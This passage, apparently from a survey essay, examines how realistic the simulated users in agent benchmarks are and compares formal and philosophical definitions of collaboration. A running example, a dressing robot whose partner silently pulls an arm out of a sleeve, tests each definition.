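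A simulated customer that follows its script can behave differently from a real one, who may say that airplane mode is off without looking, or switch off the Wi-Fi instead. The telecom test deliberately limits such behaviour, and Barres and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explicitly model the gap in understanding between an expert and a novice. Scores of 98% therefore show that agents can guide customers who mostly do as they're told. The verified model of Bob's home care had a similar limit, because it assumed that a missing pill had been swallowed.

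Two studies replaced the simulated users of the older τ-bench with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 participants carry out all 165 retail and airline tasks, and compared the participants with 31 simulators. The simulated users were too polite and too similar to one another. They gave all their details at the start, and when the agent made a mistake they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. Agents succeeded more often with simulated users than with people.

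The study combines six measures into an index from 0 to 100. Four compare behaviour, one compares how often the agent succeeds, and one compares the ratings users give afterwards. For each behaviour, with M the simulator's figure and H the human one, the score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, if people thanked the agent in 20% of messages and a simulator did so in 60%, the score would be 100 × 40/80 = 50. The best simulator scored 76.0 on the index, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, and four models trained to imitate users or human behaviour scored 47 to 67.

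The separate measures are more informative than the total. On communication style, the simulators in the paper's main comparison scored between 22 and 61, while people scored 87. The best simulator estimated the agent's success rate nearly as well as another group of people did, with an average error of 9.6 percentage points against 8.1. A well-chosen simulator may therefore be adequate for estimating how many tasks an agent completes but a poor guide to what its users will tolerate. Simulated users also gave more favourable ratings than people did, and the benchmark's pass-or-fail score was only weakly related to how people rated the conversation.

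Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate on the retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending only on which user simulator they chose. They then had people take the place of the simulated user in 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent never completed with a simulated user to tasks it always completed, so its average success rate with simulated users was 50%. With participants in the United States, it was 45.2%.

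The agreement is close partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other. The agent completed 30.8% of the tasks at which it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of those at which it had succeeded 60% of the time. Part of the first difference is expected, because the team sorted the tasks using five simulated runs each, and an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task fails all five runs about a third of the time. The team could have measured how much this contributed by running a fresh set of simulations.

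The agent, GPT-4o, succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the team allowed for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the latter comes from only 22 participants. Newer models may do better, but a benchmark with one standard simulated customer would not reveal such a difference in any model.

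Collaborative Gym shows that simulated users can also make an agent look worse. The GPT-4o agent delivered a travel plan in 73.5% of sessions with simulated users and in every session with real users, who kept going until they had one. The agent failed in similar ways with both groups (the rank correlation across error types was 0.80). Sessions with simulated users therefore predicted fairly well which mistakes the agent would make, but predicted poorly whether people would work around them.

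## Why the cases do not share one definition of collaboration

A support agent, a kitchen robot and a convoy driver all have partners who may stop cooperating without explanation. Suppose a robot is helping someone into a jacket, and when the left sleeve is past the elbow, the person pulls their arm out without saying anything. The person may have an itch, find the sleeve painful, think that arm is finished, or no longer want the jacket.

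The table applies the formal description from each of the seven cases to this event. Only the dressing requirements deal with anything similar, so the other rows apply a description to a task its creators never considered.

| Description | How the event appears | What the robot owes the person | Guarantee, and what it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint persistent goal (convoy, helicopters) | Only through what it reveals about beliefs and goals | Not to give up the dressing until both know it is over | Neither partner drops out without trying to tell the other, if both made the commitment and signals get through |
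| Goal-based requirements (dressing robot) | As a trigger or a failed expectation | Whatever response the requirements list, such as a pause | The response comes in time, if the robot detects the movement and works as specified |
| Agent models (home care, table leg) | As an action, if somebody put it in the model | Whatever its rules prescribe | The checked property holds in the model, and in reality only if the person does what the model allows |
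| Strategy synthesis (evacuation) | As a move the robot doesn't control, with a probability | Nothing beyond the designer's goal and constraints | Success within a limit with a set probability, if the estimates of behaviour are right |
| Assistance game (building) | As evidence of what the person wants | The action that best serves the person's likely wishes | The highest expected reward, if the robot can compute it and its model of the person is right |
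| Ad hoc teamwork (kitchen) | As a move by an unfamiliar partner | Nothing beyond what raises the shared score | None, only an average score with test partners |
| Language-model agent (support call) | As a message, tool result or notification, if something reports it | Whatever its instructions and the conversation require | None in advance, though a program can check the result |

Under the convoy definition, a person who has privately given up on the jacket is still committed to telling the robot. If they give no sign, either they still want the jacket, they have broken the commitment, or they never made one. A robot that relies on the definition will assume they still want it and follow the arm with the sleeve. Pulling the arm away could itself be the sign, but only if both partners take it as one.

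The dressing robot built by Rafiq and colleagues pauses and offers a choice when the force exceeds 35 newtons. That is a good response, but an arm that slides out smoothly may never exert that much force. An agent model may not include such an event at all, as with Bob's discarded pill.

Strategy synthesis has a different weakness. If the goal is to get the jacket on within two minutes with a probability of at least 90%, the withdrawn arm is only a delay. The goal doesn't require the robot to stop, and if grasping the arm were a possible action that usually worked, the strategy might include it. The designer would have to add a separate rule against grasping it.

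The assistance game handles the event more naturally, because the robot is trying to find out what the person wants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who want the jacket pull an arm away 5% of the time, and people who want to stop do so 60% of the time. If the robot started with a 10% chance that the person wants to stop, the pull raises it to

0.06 / (0.06 + 0.045) ≈ 57%

and the robot should at least ask. But the goal in an assistance game never changes. If the person has cooperated for half the dressing, the robot may already have lowered the chance to 1%, and the same pull then raises it only to about 11%. The robot will probably assume an itch when the person has in fact changed their mind.

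A robot trained like the kitchen agents might do even worse, because the reward in training always counted soup and nobody ever decided they didn't want any. The telecom agent would see a silent withdrawal as a slow reply. Collaborative Gym would at least notify both partners of a change to the shared workspace.

### Where the descriptions differ

The descriptions disagree largely because they define the shared goal differently. In the convoy, it is an attitude that both partners hold. By that definition, collaboration on dressing can end while the sleeve is still on the arm. In the dressing requirements, the evacuation strategies and the telecom test, the goal is an outcome, which a robot could bring about against the person's wishes. In the assistance game and the kitchen, the goal is a reward. The assistance game's reward represents what the person wants, so stopping can earn the most,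 whereas the kitchen's designer chose the reward in advance, and stopping earns nothing.

Of the seven definitions, only the convoy one clearly places an obligation on the person. KAOS treats the person's share of the work as an expectation, and most of the others treat the person as part of the robot's surroundings. Leaving out the obligation seems right for care, since nobody should owe an explanation to a robot that is dressing them. But the robot then has to infer from the person's behaviour what a committed partner would have told it.

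The descriptions also represent the person differently. The convoy definition gives the person beliefs and goals, and the home-care model adds rules for acting on them. The table-leg model and the evacuation strategies use probabilities, while the assistance game combines a hidden goal with a probability for each action. A model of the person's beliefs and goals can distinguish someone who pulls away because of an itch from someone who is refusing, but it is hard to check. Researchers can estimate a probability by counting how often people pull away, but the count doesn't show why they did.

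The guarantees rest on different assumptions, so one may hold where another fails. Someone who never agreed to be dressed falls outside the convoy definition, but a requirement that the robot pause still protects them. If the sleeve hides the elbow, the robot may miss the trigger for the pause, but a person who feels committed may speak up.

### Intentions that fit together

Philosophers have argued about similar choices for about four decades. Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, builds shared intention from the intentions of individuals. Two people share an intention to travel to Boston if

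- each intends that they travel there together,
- each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other into the trunk of a car,
- each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other on the way,
- each will keep the intention if, and only if, the other does, other things being equal, and
- all this is more or less out in the open.

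Collaborators' detailed plans can differ as long as they are compatible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives the example of two people washing dishes. Their plans are compatible if one plans to use a certain detergent and the other hot water, but not if they insist on different detergents.

This theory is attractive because it explains helpfulness without any special kind of attitude. A traveller who intends that both travellers reach Boston, and sees that the other can't manage the luggage, has an ordinary practical reason to carry it. Bratman also imagines a string quartet whose members have been reading Ayn Rand and insist that they owe each other nothing, yet can still play together beautifully. Engineers already know how to build planners, so the theory is an appealing starting point for a robot.

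One objection is that people can intend only what they control, and nobody controls a partner. Bratman replies that if each traveller will continue as long as the other does, each can be confident that their own intention will lead to the trip. A smaller difficulty is that partners need only intend their plans to fit, so they could share an intention and still fail completely to coordinate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* point out.

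The pulled arm is a harder case because once the person no longer intends to be dressed, the robot's intention should lapse too, and under Bratman's theory it has no further duty to someone left half-dressed in a cold room. Bratman thinks that moral obligations are common in shared activities but treats them as separate from the shared intention, so a designer would have to add them. The theory best fits SharedPlans, which uses many of the same elements, and it also suits people planning a trip with a language model. Bratman offers the five conditions as sufficient but not necessary for acting together, so a care team that lacks some of them doesn't refute the theory.

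### A commitment that neither partner can cancel

*A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert, 2022) starts from a case very like the pulled arm. José and Marta are walking to the bank when José suddenly stops. Marta is in a position to demand an explanation and rebuke him, but a passer-by is not. If José would rather go home, he needs Marta's agreement and can't just announce that he is leaving.

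Gilbert explains this through joint commitment. People act together when each acts in light of their joint commitment to endorse a goal "as a body", which means behaving together like a single agent with that goal. They create the commitment by openly expressing their readiness for it, and neither can cancel it alone. The commitment doesn't consist of personal intentions, so getting to the bank would still be Marta and José's collective goal even if Marta secretly planned to start a quarrel halfway and José planned to complain about his knee.

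Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, had already turned such observations into three tests for any account of shared intention based on personal intentions. The account must allow for partners without matching personal intentions, explain why each needs the other's agreement to withdraw, and explain what they owe each other. Bratman's conditions don't cover the two saboteurs, since neither intends the walk. This counts against Bratman only if the saboteurs share an intention, which is far from obvious.

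Gilbert's theory is strongest in explaining why leaving silently is wrong and not just unhelpful. It is also stricter than the convoy definition, under which a driver who discovers that the goal is impossible only has to tell the other driver. Under Gilbert's theory, José has to ask to leave, unless he can't go on, in which case he may simply say so. This strictness suits the support call, where the customer and the agent agree on a €10 limit for roaming and neither should be able to change it alone.

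Under the strict version, a robot helping someone dress could rebuke them for pulling away, and the person would need the robot's agreement to stop, which is absurd. Gilbert does allow background understandings to change the terms. In one example, Patty meets Fred on Fifth Avenue and they walk together for as long as that suits them both, so Patty may stop whenever she likes. A care robot needs a one-way understanding that lets the person, but not the robot, leave at will, but then the person's commitment barely binds them.

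The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports the philosopher Raimo Tuomela's objection that people say a large company believes things even though a worker on its assembly line has never expressed readiness to share those beliefs. Gilbert answers that a convention can make the board's belief count as the company's. A similar convention would have to make a support agent's promises count as the company's, since the customer wants the company, not just the program, to keep to the €10 limit.

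### Goals without shared intentions

Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022), in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, give an account of joint action that doesn't specify what has to be in anybody's mind. "The leaves fell from the tree" is true of each leaf, but leaves can block a drain together without any single leaf blocking it. Actions can likewise have a goal collectively, when something coordinates them in a way that would normally help to bring that goal about. What coordinates them might be an intention, a habit or, in the case of foraging bees, scent marks.

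Two hunters, each unaware of the other, shoot the same bear at the same moment. Neither shot alone would kill it, but together they do. Two friends hunting together kill a bear in the same way. In both cases, each shot has the goal of killing the bear, but only the friends' shots are coordinated towards that goal, so only their shots have it as a collective goal.

The account's main advantage for care is that it applies to people whose intentions nobody can establish. Someone with advanced dementia may raise an arm as the sleeve approaches, and the robot may slow down in response. Their movements have a collective goal even if the person couldn't say what it is. The account also fits the table-leg handover and the kitchen.

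The account may include too much, however. Suppose a smuggler hires two couriers who have never heard of each other and schedules them to deliver two halves of a machine. The schedule coordinates their actions towards one outcome, so by this account the couriers seem to be acting jointly. The account also doesn't specify what partners owe each other when one withdraws. Butterfill and Sinigaglia acknowledge that cooperation or commitment might be essential. They also found that with almost any example, some listeners disagreed about who was acting jointly, and they came to see this disagreement as informative.

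Singh (1990), in *Group Intentions*, objected earlier to starting from the members' minds. Mutual belief is hard to establish over unreliable channels, and it treats all members alike, although real groups have structure. In a team building a house, the crew that builds the walls may leave for another job without caring about the roof, yet the team as a whole intends to put the roof on after the walls.

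Singh says that a group intends p if it has a strategy, with a part for each member, that brings about p whenever the group carries it out correctly. In the main example, four blue agents try to surround a red one on a grid, and each agent's strategy is to reach a particular side of it. The group intends to win because winning follows if all four succeed, even though none of them individually intends it. This definition describes well a home-care team with fixed roles, or kitchen agents that have only a trained rule of action.

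Without further conditions, the definition implies that a group intends every unavoidable side effect. If the jacket can't go on without ruffling the person's hair, the group counts as intending to ruffle it. Singh's second version solves this by recording what each strategy is meant to achieve. The pulled arm remains a problem because the definition covers only what happens when the group carries out its strategy correctly. If the strategy requires the arm to stay in the sleeve, pulling it out departs from the strategy, and the definition doesn't specify what the robot should do next.

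### Specifying who depends on whom

Engineers can also specify the dependencies between partners without defining collaboration. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes hard dependencies, where the joint activity can't go ahead without a partner's help, from soft ones, where help isn't necessary but improves the result, as with the warning "Watch your step." To support these dependencies, partners need to observe what matters about each other, predict each other well enough to plan, and direct each other when necessary.

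The designer lists the subtasks and uses colours to show how well one partner could perform each and how the other could help. In the case of the pulled arm, the robot would be rated yellow (not fully reliable) for noticing that the arm has left the sleeve, because the sleeve can hide the elbow. It would be rated red (no capacity) for deciding whether to carry on, because that decision belongs to the person. The robot therefore needs a way to get that decision, such as treating a pull as an instruction to stop. None of the philosophical accounts leads so directly to a requirement, and the method fits the dressing robot and the home-care team well.

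Solving one dependency can create another. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a blind person who relies on a guide dog to find the way then needs to be able to tell the dog where to go. Likewise, in the dressing case, once a pull means "stop", the person needs a way to scratch an itch without stopping the dressing.

*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) had earlier used this approach to criticise a popular ten-level scale of machine autonomy. In one example, a computer stops presenting options to a person and starts choosing among them without waiting for a request. This may count as a higher level of autonomy, but the person can no longer see the options or decide when the computer should choose. A scale that records only how much the machine does by itself does not capture either of these losses.

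The method assumes that there is a joint activity. A railway engine and a cargo car are interdependent only because they have cargo to move together, and without that task the engine could leave the car behind. When the person pulls an arm away, the designer needs to know whether the joint activity is still going on, and can't determine that from a table of dependencies.

### Promising only one's own behaviour

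Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, begins with the rule that no agent can promise anything on behalf of another. This is the basis of promise theory, which Burgess developed for software that maintains computers without central control. One agent offers a behaviour, another may accept it, and the first influences the second only as far as the offer and the acceptance overlap. With + for an offer and − for an acceptance, the dressing looks like this:

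- robot to person: + put the jacket on
- person to robot: − put the jacket on

Pulling the arm away can then count as withdrawing the acceptance, and the person owes no explanation. The robot can also promise to stop if the arm leaves the sleeve. Such a conditional promise is complete only if the robot also promises to check for the condition, because it cannot keep the first promise without a way to detect that the arm has left the sleeve.

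By the same rule, no assistant in Electric Elves could have promised that its user would attend a meeting. The approach fits the dressing requirements well because all the published ones constrain the robot.

Its treatment of responsibility is harder to accept. Burgess's "Downstream Principle" gives the receiver the final decision over what happens, which is what the person being dressed needs when pulling away. But Burgess also concludes that a receiver let down by a provider has only its own policy to blame, since it could have arranged another provider. Someone who can't dress alone and has only one robot has no other provider. Burgess treats moral blame as a separate human judgement and holds that a promise creates no obligation, so a convoy driver could withdraw a promise and drive away.

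### One definition, or translations between several

Butterfill and Sinigaglia suggest a way to test whether rival accounts describe the same thing. Researchers would first restate each account without claims about what causes people's actions, and then investigate which mechanisms produce the features it describes. If the mechanism for planning together also produces commitment, Bratman and Gilbert may have described parts of one phenomenon. If the mechanisms are separate, there may be several kinds of acting together, much as there are several kinds of memory. The designer of a machine can partly decide the answer for that machine, by building in planning without commitment or commitment without much planning.

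Singh's definition shows that one account can sometimes contain another. Its basic form doesn't require members to know that they belong to a group. Stronger versions require them to know how their own parts interact with the others', to know everyone's strategy, or to mutually believe that everyone has their part of the strategy. With this last requirement and a similar one about the purpose of the strategies, Singh's definition closely matches an early version of SharedPlans by Grosz and Sidner. Designers can therefore choose how much mutual knowledge a team needs without changing theories.

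For the dressing robot, translation could start from an agreement in plain language, such as "if I pull my arm away, stop and ask me". In promise theory, this becomes a conditional promise by the robot. In temporal logic, it becomes

G (arm_out ⇒ F[0,2] (paused ∧ asked))

so that within two seconds of the arm leaving the sleeve, the robot has paused and asked. Engineers can use this formula for model checking or for synthesis. Doherty and Heintz, in *Delegation‐Based Collaboration*, define delegation as handing over a task made up of a plan, a goal and constraints, and the rule could be one of the constraints. All these versions require the pause. What the formula loses is that the robot owes the pause to this particular person, who may complain if it doesn't happen and may agree to change the rule.

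Translating an obligation into a probability can lose more. The convoy definition implies that a partner who gives up will let the other know, but a probabilistic model needs a figure for how often people do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of those who pull an arm away want to stop, and that 60% of these say so, while everyone else stays silent. Among the silent ones, the share who want to stop is

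(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

A robot that treats silence as continued commitment would go on dressing everyone who stays silent. The definition is right about committed partners, but the robot has applied it to people who may never have committed. Any translation of the definition should therefore include the assumption that the partners have committed, along with the rule.

Engineers can build and check all seven kinds of system without a single definition of collaboration, and a definition loose enough to cover them all would probably give a designer very little guidance. Before choosing a formalism, it would be more useful to decide whether the person may stop without giving a reason and what counts as stopping. When a robot helps someone dress, the person should be free to stop, and the robot should treat a pulled-away arm as stopping until it learns otherwise. In a convoy,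 a driver should tell the other driver before leaving, and a missed turn shouldn't count as leaving.
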